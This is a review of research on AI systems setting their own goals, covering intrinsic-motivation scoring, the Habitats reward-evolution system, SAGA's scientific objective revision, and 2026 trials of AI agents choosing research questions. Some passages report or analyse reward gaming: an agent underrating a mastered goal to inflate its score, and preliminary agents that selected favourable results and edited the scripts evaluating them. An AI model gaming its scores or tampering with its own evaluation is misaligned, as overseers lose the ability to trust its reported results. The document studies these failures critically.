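| Set the learnable machine correctly (achievable but underrated) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Press the predictable machine's button (mastered) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Make the display show a ninth image (impossible, and the robot knows it) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair a broken sensor (overrated) | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

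The robot chooses the learnable machine. As it practises, its estimate rises towards 0.8, the score falls to zero and the robot moves on. An agent that only maximised value would keep pressing the predictable machine's button.

The formula also handles the noisy display. Suppose the robot's goal is for the display to show a particular one of the eight images, and it correctly estimates the probability as 1/8. On average, its error is −1/8 in seven looks out of eight and +7/8 in the other, so the errors average to zero. An agent rewarded for the size of its errors, regardless of sign, would earn about 0.22 per look and keep watching.

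The last row of the table is a problem for exploration. The robot has a false belief about the sensor and would learn something by testing it, but the result would be disappointing, so under the formula it avoids the test. Gershman treats this avoidance as evidence that the formula describes people. He cites findings that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend both to underestimate their risk and to avoid the genetic test. But a laboratory would usually want its robot to discover that it is too optimistic.

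Chu and Schulz studied self-chosen goals in an experiment with four- and five-year-olds, who entered a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and some that they had to jump for. Most children took an easy pencil when the experimenters simply asked for one, but they tended to jump for a high one when the experimenters suggested playing a game to get it. Gershman suggests that children choose goals with less predictable outcomes because these teach them more about their own abilities. The results fit his formula, but they would also fit other measures of learning.

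The robot also can't look up the true values in the table. If it could, it would already have corrected its estimate from 30% to 80%. It therefore has to predict which goals are likely to surprise it, perhaps from its past errors with similar goals. Gershman says the framework is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm, and he reports no experiments with it.

### Keeping expectations low

Gershman argues that an agent would find it hard to raise this score by deceiving itself. If it made everything rewarding, its estimates would catch up and the score would fall to zero. If it inflated its errors by learning more slowly, it would collect less reward.

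The second reply fails for a goal that the agent has already mastered. If the robot succeeds at the predictable machine 90% of the time but keeps its estimate at 0.1, it scores $0.9-0.1=0.8$ on every attempt, more than the 0.5 it could get from the learnable machine. Poor estimates can reduce reward while the robot is learning, because many algorithms use them to decide which actions to reinforce, but once the robot has a good policy, it can keep succeeding with a wrong estimate.

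Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error:

$$\alpha V_g+(1-\alpha)U_g=V_g-(1-\alpha)\hat V_g.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the predictable machine scores 0.45 if the robot's estimate is accurate and 0.85 if the estimate stays at 0.1. The learnable machine scores 0.65, so the robot would again score higher by underrating the task it has mastered. This incentive disappears only when $\alpha=1$, and the robot is then back to maximising value.

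Whether the robot can exploit this depends on how much it controls its own estimates. If a fixed learning rule updates them after every attempt, the robot can't deliberately hold one at 0.1. It could still keep choosing goals for which the rule works badly. For example, if the part of the program that makes the estimates can't distinguish one easy goal from many hard ones, it will keep underrating the easy goal, and the robot will keep returning to it. This is another case of the noisy-TV problem, caused here by an inadequate model.

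The reply about making everything rewarding holds only if the agent cannot keep raising its reward. A constant reward brings no further gain once the agent's estimates catch up, but an agent that could raise its reward from 1 to 2 and then to 4 would exceed its estimates each time. Gershman's agent cannot do this because reaching a goal always gives a reward of 1. The designer has fixed that number, the set of possible goals, the learning rule and the formula, so the agent chooses only which goal to pursue and how.

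### Habitats: a population of rewards

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that writes whole reward functions. It keeps a population of pairs, each made up of a reward, written as a short Python program, and a policy trained to maximise that reward. The programs can use anything the simulator reports, such as a robot's speed or the cards on a table. Each generation has five steps:

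1. Train a new policy from scratch for every new reward. Policies from earlier generations stay as they are.
2. Run every policy and score it under every reward in the population. The results form a table called the cross-fitness matrix.
3. Keep a pair only if its policy scores higher on its own reward than every other policy does, and also beats a policy that acts at random.
4. Give the results to a language model called the Planner. It decides how many new rewards to create, picks up to three surviving rewards as parents for each, and writes an instruction describing the change it wants. It can also ask for a reward with no parents.
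5. Give each instruction and the parents' code to a second language model, the Mutator, which writes the new reward. Discard the program if it doesn't run, and allow up to three more attempts.

Here is an invented example from a card game in which a player lays cards in three positions. Because the rewards may use different scales, the scores in each column are rescaled to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best.

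| | Reward A: rising order | Reward B: rising in equal steps | Reward C: three of a kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Policy B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Policy B beats policy A on A's own reward, so pair A disappears and pairs B and C remain. This can happen because each policy has limited training time, and a policy that learned a harder task may also do better at an easier one.

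The system computes two numbers from the matrix. Specialist quality is the average of each policy's score on its own reward, here $(0.8+1+1)/3\approx0.93$. Behavioural diversity measures how differently the policies' rows of scores are distributed. For two rows $f_i$ and $f_j$, the distance is

$$1-\frac{f_i\cdot f_j}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert f_j\rVert},$$

which is 0 if the rows have the same proportions and 1 if the policies never score on the same reward. The distance is about 0.21 between A and B and 1 for each of the other two pairs, so the average is about 0.74.

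Comparing behaviour in this way catches rewards that differ only in their code, because if two programs lead to the same behaviour, their policies' rows will look alike. But the survival rule doesn't check whether a reward is useful, so a reward for a pointless trick survives if its policy learns the trick better than the other policies do.

### Results, and the suggestions in the instructions

Bolouri and colleagues ran Habitats in four simulated environments: the card game, a cart with a pole attached, a one-legged hopper and a running body called Cheetah. They compared it with two simpler versions. In Direct Mutation, there is no Planner, and the Mutator varies each surviving reward. Independent Generation writes new rewards without building on the survivors. The researchers ran each method three times in each environment. The table shows averages for the final populations.

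| Method | Specialist quality | Behavioural diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Direct Mutation | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Independent Generation | 0.75 | 0.16 |

Habitats had the highest final diversity in all four environments. It led less consistently in quality, and Direct Mutation had higher average quality across all generations (0.84 against 0.78).

Two features of the experiment make the diversity result weaker than it looks. Each method's diversity depends on the rewards that method wrote, so the three figures aren't on a common scale. The researchers also gave the Planner the current diversity figure and told it to explore more widely when quality was high and diversity was low. The result shows that the Planner followed this instruction successfully, but not that the extra variety was worth having.

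Some of the rewards were more elaborate than anything in the instructions. In the card game, early rewards were given for cards in rising order. Later ones were given for equal steps between cards, for two cards whose sum equalled the third, or for three prime numbers with the largest in the middle. In one run, a policy trained on a reward combining factors and equal steps replaced four simpler specialists, and the population became less varied. The Planner and Mutator then produced new rewards that restored the variety.

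The paper's clearest example of a new behaviour is a Cheetah that gallops backwards. The description of the Cheetah given to the language models listed "running backward" as a possible objective, so the idea came from the people who wrote the description, although the paper presents it as an objective that evolved without a target from the experimenters. The system did something useful by turning this suggestion into a working reward and a stable gait. People also told the Mutator to keep rewards simple and to aim for interesting and diverse behaviour, and they fixed the simulators, the information available to the reward programs, the training method and the survival rule.

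### Reusing the evolved skills

Bolouri and colleagues also tested whether the policies were useful for tasks from outside the system. Before evolution began, they fixed ten card tasks, such as sorting cards, collecting triplets and emptying the hand quickly. They later picked 15 surviving policies at random from each method and froze them. A new agent then learned to choose which of the 15 to follow at each move. For comparison, an ordinary agent learned each task from scratch for 20,000 episodes.

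The table shows each library's win rate against the ordinary agent. A tie counts as half a win, so 50% means the two did equally well.

| Episodes spent learning to use the library | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 5,000 | 46.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 61.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 20,000 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |

With a Habitats library, an agent could therefore match or beat the ordinary agent in half as many episodes. This is better evidence than the diversity scores because all three methods were tested on the same tasks. But the lead over Direct Mutation at 10,000 episodes was less than one task in ten, and many results were ties. Averaged over the three runs, the agent with the Habitats library scored higher than the ordinary agent on three tasks, the same on five and lower on two.

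The ten tasks were also similar to tasks the system had already trained on. They included rising order, triplets and a "sandwich" of two equal cards around a different one, and Habitats had evolved rewards for all three. Nobody gave the system the test tasks, but a language model prompted to invent card games is likely to produce the same patterns as a researcher. The test shows that self-written objectives can prepare an agent for familiar kinds of tasks.

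The saving also excludes the training needed to build the library, which was 20,000 episodes for each policy. Building the library is worthwhile only if people reuse it for enough tasks.

Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that they used few environments and runs, and that total computation differed between the methods. The survival rule can also discard a good pair when scores are nearly equal in a limited number of test runs. All the language models were versions of Gemini. With the strongest, Gemini 4 Argon, final diversity in the card game reached 0.80. Diversity was lower with Gemini 3.8 Flash than with the older 3.5 Flash, so a newer model did not always give more variety. Bolouri and colleagues do not claim that the system could keep inventing objectives forever, since its environments are bounded. They also warn that outside a simulator, it could produce unintended goals or exploit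 flaws in its own evaluation.

### SAGA: revising objectives during a scientific search

Habitats has no purpose beyond a varied set of skills. Scientists usually want something specific, such as a new antibiotic, even if they cannot say exactly how to score one. SAGA (Scientific Autonomous Goal-evolving Agent) starts from such a purpose and revises the objectives along the way. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as two nested loops.

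A scientist describes the purpose in ordinary language and can add background information, starting objectives and starting candidates. The outer loop then repeats four steps:

1. The Planner, a language-model agent, compares the purpose with the results so far. It proposes measurable objectives and, if needed, a weight for each.
2. The Implementer turns each objective into a working scoring program. It can search the web for existing methods and software. If it finds no reliable way to compute an objective, the Planner has to propose another.
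3. The Optimizer searches for candidates that score well. This is the inner loop, which by default uses a language model to propose new candidates from the best existing ones.
4. The Analyzer examines the scores and the candidates themselves, and reports what is still wrong.

Scientists can take part in the outer loop to different degrees.

| Mode | What scientists do in each round | What the system does alone |
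|---|---|---|
| Co-pilot | Accept or revise both the analysis and the proposed objectives | Write scoring programs and search for candidates |
| Semi-pilot | Review the analysis and give feedback | Also choose the objectives |
| Autopilot | Nothing | Everything in the outer and inner loops |

To find out what the outer loop contributed, Du and colleagues also ran the Optimizer alone, with its starting objectives fixed. In the antibiotic task, it raised predicted activity against *E. coli*, but its molecules looked much less like usable drugs. In a search for magnets without rare-earth elements, it did well on magnetisation and supply risk, but its materials were not stable enough.

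The simplest case was a process for separating butanol from water. An agent rewarded only for product purity achieved full separation, but its design included equipment that did not improve the separation. The objective left out cost, so removing that equipment would not have increased the reward. SAGA added objectives for cost and complexity and found cheaper designs with purity still close to ideal.

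In one antibiotic run in autopilot mode, the Analyzer reported that candidates with higher predicted activity tended to be less drug-like. It also found that many of the best-scoring molecules contained chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly. The Planner then added an objective for metabolic stability, and the Implementer wrote a program to score it, which experts later validated. The next candidates were more drug-like and still had high predicted activity.

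The new objectives also improved the results of REINVENT4, a separate program that designs molecules using a different search method. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the objectives. The objectives were mostly properties that chemists already know how to check. SAGA's contribution was to identify which checks the search needed and add them without human intervention.

### Laboratory tests and the three modes

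Du and colleagues had 28 of the antibiotic candidates made and tested. Four reduced the growth of *E. coli* by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a helper substance that opens the bacterium's outer membrane, so the result doesn't show that they would work alone. Only one of the four had little toxicity for two kinds of human cell at its effective concentration. That molecule was very different from known antibiotics, but it needed 128 micrograms per millilitre, while one of the more toxic molecules worked at 16. Du and colleagues describe the less toxic molecule as a starting point that needs to be more potent and to enter the bacterium more easily.

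They also tested 24 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system, and three bound to it. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest with a p-value of 0.03, whereas no single standard measure reached statistical significance. Because only three bound, this is weak evidence that the combined score would rank new nanobodies well.

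The laboratory results cover only SAGA's designs. They show that a search with revised objectives can find active molecules, but not how many a fixed objective would have found. The comparison with fixed objectives is based on computed scores.

The three modes often had similar results on those scores. In the antibiotic task, all three found candidates that combined high predicted activity with drug-likeness. For superhard materials, autopilot performed about as well as the other modes on all five measures. For DNA sequences meant to be active only in one type of liver cell, feedback from scientists improved some biologically important features, but autopilot came close to the supervised modes on specificity to that cell type and did better on the sequences' variety and stability.

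Human involvement made more difference in the chemical process task. With less of it, the results varied more, particularly in how much material had to flow through the system. The outcome was sensitive to the weights chosen for the objectives. In the nanobody task, scientists using semi-pilot mode noticed that the predicted structure of one important loop was unreliable. In response, SAGA proposed increasing the weight on structural confidence and allowing the loop to form a helix.

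These comparisons give little evidence of how well autopilot would work where computers cannot check the results well. People chose the final evaluation measures, and the system did not see them during the search. But a program could compute all of these measures, as well as every objective SAGA could adopt. Du and colleagues accept that problems that programs cannot check this way would need feedback from human experts or an automated laboratory. They recommend autopilot where scientists have specified the constraints well and have reason to trust the system.

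Even in autopilot mode, people set the purpose, the starting objectives and the kind of thing to design. If the purpose is to treat a disease, SAGA cannot yet decide whether to look for a small molecule, an antibody or a DNA sequence. Agents that choose the research question would take over part of that decision. Whether a person who fixes only the meta-objective still sets the goals depends partly on what "setting" means.

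### A fixed objective against a changing set

SAGA's fixed objectives were deliberately incomplete starting points. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, made a harder comparison, with a fixed objective that an expert had chosen well. Their system wrote programs to solve large logic puzzles efficiently. In these puzzles, the solver must set each of $N$ variables to true or false so that a long list of conditions holds. The choice of objective matters because testing on large puzzles takes a lot of computation, and a program that is fast on small ones may become very slow on large ones.

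Instead of replacing one objective with another, the system kept all the objectives that its language models had written and let them vote on the programs. An objective's weight depended on its agreement with the others:

$$w_i\propto\max(m_i,0)\times0.9^{a_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the median correlation between objective $i$'s ranking of the programs and the other objectives' rankings, and $a_i$ is its age in rounds. Suppose A, B and C are three new objectives. The rankings of A and B correlate at 0.8, those of A and C at −0.2, and those of B and C at −0.4. The medians are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.3 for C, so A gets 60% of the weight, B gets 40% and C gets none.

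This protects the search from a single badly written objective, but it would also remove C's influence if C were the only objective that measured something important. Zhang and colleagues recognise this danger and use another language model, the meta-agent, to review the objectives and adjust their weights. The meta-agent can make the same mistakes as the other models, especially since they all run on the same underlying model.

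The experiment compared this changing set with the expert's formula, which predicted how long a program would take on large puzzles from its results on smaller ones. Each run started from the same program and tried 166 new designs. The researchers recorded the largest puzzle size at which a run's programs could solve more than half of 100 puzzles within a fixed budget. For the starting program, that size was 453 variables.

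| Objective | Largest size solved |
|---|---|
| Expert's fixed formula, first run | 2,560 |
| Expert's fixed formula, second run | 640 |
| Changing set, with the meta-agent | 1,280 |
| Changing set, without the meta-agent | 905 |

The fixed formula produced both the best and the worst result. Its first run also found the fastest program in the study at the largest size. There were too few runs to tell whether a changing set of objectives does better on average, or how much of the difference was luck. They do show that letting a system rewrite its objectives doesn't always improve on one good objective from an expert.

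However, the fixed formula could rank a program highly without evidence that it worked on large puzzles. In an archive of 414 programs, the formula gave second place to one that nobody had tested on puzzles with more than 320 variables, because its results on small puzzles followed a very smooth curve. A program that had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables came only sixth. The changing set of objectives ranked the formula's second-place program 172nd, because by then the set included objectives that rewarded results on large puzzles.

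Zhang and colleagues argue that giving a system a meta-objective moves the gaming problem up one level without removing it. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, their agents drifted from the goal, selected favourable results and edited the scripts that evaluated them. The researchers therefore gave each agent in the main experiments a fixed role and limited what it could change.

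## What happens when AI agents choose the research questions

SAGA revises its objectives, but a scientist gives it the problem. In several trials from 2026, AI agents made more of the choices themselves. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it search the web, write and run code, and keep working for hours or days. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions: setting the area, choosing a specific question within it, and selecting which results to show. Someone also has to choose the hypotheses and experiments. In earlier demonstrations of AI research, people set the area and selected the results, while the systems came up with ideas within that area. The 2026 trials differ in which of these decisions they gave to the agents, so they don't all test the same thing.

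### 936 agents over 12 weeks

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors (dated 19 November 2026, according to Torres, 2026, in *No. 036*), describes the largest trial. For 12 weeks, 35 laboratories ran a total of 936 agents, which shared a preprint server and a chat workspace.

People chose the broad themes, such as how to train language models after their initial training. Times Higher Education reports that the agents then chose the specific hypotheses, designs and analyses, and that each agent typically took one study from the literature review to publication. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the human operators also provided hardware and budgets, but were supposed to leave all coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. In total, the agents produced 936 studies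 with code and data.

To judge the results, the researchers matched 202 agent studies with 202 recent human preprints and removed the authors' names. Two of Google's Gemini models then rated the full texts on a 10-point scale.

| Criterion | Average agent score minus average human score |
|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
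| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' papers also scored higher on clarity, but their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory to join, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

The high scores for rigour are also less convincing because the Gemini models only read the papers. In the same trial, all 21 set-ups in which an AI model judged papers from the text alone failed a simple check that used scrambled words. The verdicts were different when an agent turned 276 reviewer criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect, which is hard to reconcile with the high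 score for matching claims to evidence. Human authors make this mistake too, so its frequency here doesn't show that the agents were worse.

A separate comparison of 125 agent studies and 166 human papers found a much larger gap in new ideas. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Maier gives the human figure as 90% and explains that the comparison covers only continual learning, the problem of teaching a network new things without making it forget old ones. In addition, 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built.

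This comparison favours the human papers, because all 166 had been accepted at major conferences, where reviewers look for new methods, while the agent studies had not passed any such selection. The 202 human preprints had not necessarily passed one either, and the agent studies scored only 0.39 points lower than those on novelty. The two comparisons used different measures, so it is unclear how much of the larger gap comes from selection.

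The trial also had no group in which people picked the hypotheses and the same agents tested them, so it can't separate the effect of the agents' choice of questions from that of the rest of their work. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, the organisers acknowledge that the laboratories reported their own level of human involvement and that nobody fully verified it. All the research was computational.

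### A stored record of one researcher's taste

Researchers often call the ability to judge what is worth investigating "research taste". In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could consult a record of one person's taste. Their earlier system proposed changes, tested them and kept those that improved the score, but it drifted towards small refinements of its current best design.

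The new system studied how a simulated four-legged robot can cross a room full of cylindrical obstacles. The researchers fixed the robot's sensors, its walking controller, the simulator, the density of obstacles during training and the final test, which measured how often the robot reached its goal at six obstacle densities and gave more weight to crowded rooms. They also divided the work into 11 streams, some for a particular training method and others for new combinations or tuning. Within each stream, the agents could choose the hypothesis, the training data, the reward and additions to the network.

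Before each experiment, an agent had to write down its prediction and the result that would disprove it. Nobody could change this record after the experiment started. In one case, a design improved the score by 2.6 points, but the agents recorded the hypothesis as false because they had set a threshold of 3 points.

The record of taste, called kkanbu, is a database of one researcher's views, values and ways of reasoning. Agents consulted it when choosing what to search for in the literature, what experiment to run, what to examine in the results, and which open question to pursue next. The researchers ran the whole system once with kkanbu and once without it, with agents in the second run making these choices using only the general instructions.

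| | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments that disproved their hypothesis | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score from a newly trained policy | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments that adapted a policy after training | 5 | 0 |

Neither version drifted as the earlier system had. The version without kkanbu also produced the best trained policy. Its agents were training a student policy to control the robot by imitating an expert program. Two attempts to improve the student failed and disproved the agents' hypotheses. They analysed the failures and found that the expert turned to avoid obstacles but never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. They added braking and sidestepping to the expert, recorded new demonstrations and trained the same student again, which raised the score to 91.0.

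With kkanbu, the agents adapted a policy after training, which the others never tried. They added a filter that adjusted the robot's movements when a collision was likely, and the score rose from 87.5 to 92.4 without further training. The gain may be somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best of five filter settings on the same test.

This result mainly shows that the agents followed the researcher's record, which already listed adaptation after training as one of four areas to explore. It does not show that kkanbu discovered a promising direction. Kkanbu's own proposals included the most expensive failures, and its hypotheses were correct no more often than those made without it.

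The agents with kkanbu were better at carrying lessons from one stream to another. Without it, agents in seven streams separately worked out that the expert was the problem before one acted on it. A shared log of results, with no record of taste, might have prevented this repetition.

Zhang and colleagues note that a different researcher operated each version, so the operators may account for some of the differences. They also note that the general instructions contained much of the same taste, including the emphasis on crowded rooms and the requirement to explain why a method worked. The experiment therefore compared more human direction with less, and no version ran without human direction.

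### Letting an agent write its own question

Fujimura gave an agent more control over the question. The instructions suggested societal problems that could be studied with open data, but named no field or topic. The agent had 12 hours to write a first draft, using one laptop for its own computation.

It also had to follow a procedure for choosing a question, which ran to about 2,400 words:

1. List at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and describe what each makes possible.
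2. Look for people outside computer science who could not previously make some judgement because they lacked that capability.
3. Write at least 12 questions, with no single technology or field supplying more than a third of them.
4. Discard or revise questions that fail certain checks, such as those whose answers follow from definitions.
5. Score the candidates, send the best five to a different AI model for criticism, and adjust the scores if necessary.
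6. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

A person wrote this procedure, which is a meta-objective, and the agent supplied the questions and the scores. The procedure capped the agent's first three ideas at 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness, which pushed the agent away from whatever came to mind first.

In five consecutive runs, AI agents wrote 77 candidate questions and completed five papers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did the research, GPT-6 Astra criticised the candidate questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the first draft and reran the analysis. The records contain no research advice from people. AI reviewers from two other model families read the final papers and judged them to be at or near workshop standard, which is usually lower than the standard of a main conference.

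Fujimura reported all five runs, which matters because researchers can otherwise run a system many times and publish only the best result. For example, the most promising outputs of an earlier system, The AI Scientist-v2, were picked for submission to a workshop. Fujimura's design is slightly weaker because the first run was a pilot, and the decision to count it came after three of the later results were known.

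The trial shows that an agent can go from a broad area to a finished paper without help, but not that the agent chose questions worth answering. The external reviewers were AI models given only the papers, and there were no human-written questions for comparison.

### Two questions judged by people who had already studied them

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent did not see the papers, and the researchers who wrote them later reviewed its work.

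People chose the questions, and the agents chose the hypotheses, data and methods. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They scored better on originality, with 3 and 2 out of 4. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the expert reviewers, but the agents dropped those directions after testing them on small or artificial datasets.

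The agents therefore had more trouble judging which ideas deserved a proper test than coming up with ideas. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They asked AI tools to review their drafts and received many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made, but responded mainly by adding caveats. They spent less than half of their budget for model calls. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, one agent declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline.

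The reviewers, who also co-authored the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias but consider the papers too poor for it to have changed the verdict. The trial also covered only two questions, both about AI, which is a larger limitation.

### Choosing experiments in an unfamiliar world

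Judging a research direction is difficult partly because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *ExplorationBench* (2026) avoids this problem by placing AI systems in artificial worlds whose rules the researchers wrote. The two worlds, a small programming language and a system of logic, each come with a manual that is wrong in places. In the programming language, for example, a hidden operation changes every whole number in a program, so an instruction to print 100 prints 127.

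A system explores for four rounds, in each of which it writes programs or proofs, submits them and sees the results. After each round it loses access to the tools and must solve 70 new problems, which a program marks exactly. The score therefore measures whether the system has gathered the evidence it needs and can use it.

The researchers tested ten systems and compared exploration with several control conditions. The results for the programming language include:

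- With free exploration, the best run solved 89.0% of the problems.
- With the same number of turns but no feedback from the world, systems solved between 0.5% and 11.0%.
- With a fixed set of randomised experiments that was the same for every system, scores barely improved.
- With a replay of the experiments from a system's own best run, nine of the ten systems scored lower than they had in that run.

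The difference between free exploration and no feedback is far too large to be luck. The replay result is weaker evidence that a system learns more when it chooses each experiment in response to the last one, because it compares the best of three free runs with a single replay. Even if choosing made no difference, the best of three runs would usually score higher than one more run.

The runs of a single system also varied widely, as these results for the programming language show.

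| System | Best of three runs | Average | Worst | Given the correct rules, without exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% | 79.5% |

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol did better after exploring than when it was given the rules, perhaps because exploring also gave it practice in using them. The other two systems did worse after exploring. In the logic world, every system did better with the rules than after its own exploration. More exploration didn't always help, as 6 of the 30 runs in the programming language ended at least 3 points below an earlier score.

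*ExplorationBench* tests how well a system chooses experiments to answer a question someone has given it, "What are the rules?" The question has an exact answer, and the world responds to experiments immediately. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents also had to decide whether a weak result meant that an idea was wrong or that they had tested it badly, and no program could determine which.

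### How the trials compare

All these trials took place on computers. In 2026, a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden worked with 1,933 machine-generated hypotheses, but people set the boundaries and made selections. The count is evidence that a machine can supply many hypotheses, but not that it can pick the important ones.

| Trial | What people fixed | What agents chose | Who judged the results | What the design can't show |
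|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Society of AI Scientists* | Themes, models and budgets | Hypotheses, designs and analyses | Two AI models, from the text alone | Whether the same agents would do better with questions chosen by people |
| Zhang and colleagues | The robot, the test and the research streams, plus a record of taste in one version | Hypotheses and designs | A fixed test and a check of the code | The effect of the record apart from that of the operator |
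| Fujimura | A broad area and the procedure for choosing a question | The question and the study | AI models, from the text alone | Whether the questions were worth asking |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The question and the budget | Hypotheses, data and methods | The original authors | How often agents would fail on other questions |
| *ExplorationBench* | The world, the manual and the problems | Experiments | An exact automatic check | Whether a system can find a worthwhile question |

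SAGA, which found that automatic steering often did about as well as human steering, also relied on measures that a program could compute. The clearest failure came in the trial where human experts judged open-ended work. This could be because experts notice faults that automatic measures miss, but that trial also used a harder task and an older model than Fujimura's did.

### Why agents make narrow choices

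In *A Society of AI Scientists*, agents without human direction tended to choose small language models and minor variations on existing tests. These choices might come from the models, their instructions or the way people score the results.

Fujimura's 13 development runs are the best evidence on how instructions affect the questions agents propose. Between runs, Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that set the research area or described the intended readers, then recorded the agents' questions.

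| Instructions about the area or readers | Model | Proposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, with problems of "the AI era" welcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for AI agents |
| Computer science, for future AI research agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19 about AI behaviour or research practice |
| Computer science, for people working in the field | GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 of 15 about computer systems |
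| No fixed field, with a suggestion to study societal problems | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 of 15 about societal problems |

The last two rows come from the same model, so the model alone can't explain the change in topic. Even instructions that were not meant to suggest a topic may have done so. In one run, 7 of 15 questions concerned storage, caching and similar matters, which resembled the limits that the instructions placed on the agent's own computer. But other instructions also changed between versions, so these were not controlled experiments, and Fujimura classified the questions. Only the first run set no research area. Its agent, which also had no procedure for choosing a question, listed two mathematical questions and picked a classical probability problem, but one run is too few to show what agents usually choose when given no area.

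Humans still influence the research when agents write some of the instructions. In the system described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a departing agent can write its successor's research role, but all the agents receive the same human-written account of what good research is.

Scoring can also narrow a search. In controlled trials from *A Society of AI Scientists*, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Zhang and colleagues' earlier system, which kept only changes that improved its score, drifted in a similar way. Their new system still used a numerical score but also required agents to state and test explanations, and it did not drift, even without the record of taste. Since the researchers changed several things at once, they can't tell which change prevented the drift.

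The conclusion also depends on how people judge novelty. In a 2024 experiment described in New Atlas' *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts*, 49 researchers and a language model wrote research ideas on the same seven topics. Another 79 experts, who didn't know who had written each idea, rated the model's ideas as more novel. Fujimura cites a later study in which the model's advantage disappeared once people carried out the ideas. A trial that judges only proposals can therefore overstate a model's research taste.

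Instructions and scoring don't easily explain the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed. Their agents started with ambitious questions from experts and were told to spend more time exploring than they did. No single number rewarded them for choosing small, safe projects. When the researchers repeated one of the two trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred. This suggests that at least two models share the weakness, although newer ones may not. The researchers plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers.

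## Whether humans must keep setting the goals

In the 2026 trials, AI agents chose hypotheses and sometimes research questions, but people always wrote the instructions. Whether people must keep writing them depends on what "must" means.

| Meaning of "must" | Claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical necessity | A system can't choose goals without a rule it didn't choose, so people always set something | A fault in the reasoning |
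| Competence | People choose better goals than machines do | Machines that choose better |
| Interests | Exploration affects people, so they should decide what it looks for | A good reason to ignore the people affected |
| Safety | A system that sets its own goals could do serious harm | Reliable protection against that harm |

People often combine these claims. Ross King, whose group built the automated yeast laboratory at Chalmers, told Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, that human scientists "remain essential for defining research priorities". He said they are also needed to interpret the wider significance of results and provide ethical oversight. The remark could rest on competence, interests or safety. King and his co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova expect AI to assist scientists rather than replace them "for now", which suggests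 competence is at least part of the reason. Their own system already picks promising questions about yeast, so King is defending human control of research priorities rather than of every question.

### The argument from logic

The argument that people always set something has five steps:

1. A system that chooses goals does so by some rule, even if the rule is to pick at random.
2. If the system chose that rule, it used an earlier rule to choose it.
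3. The system has made only a finite number of choices, so this chain has a beginning.
4. The system therefore did not choose the rule at the beginning.
5. People build AI systems, so people supplied that rule.

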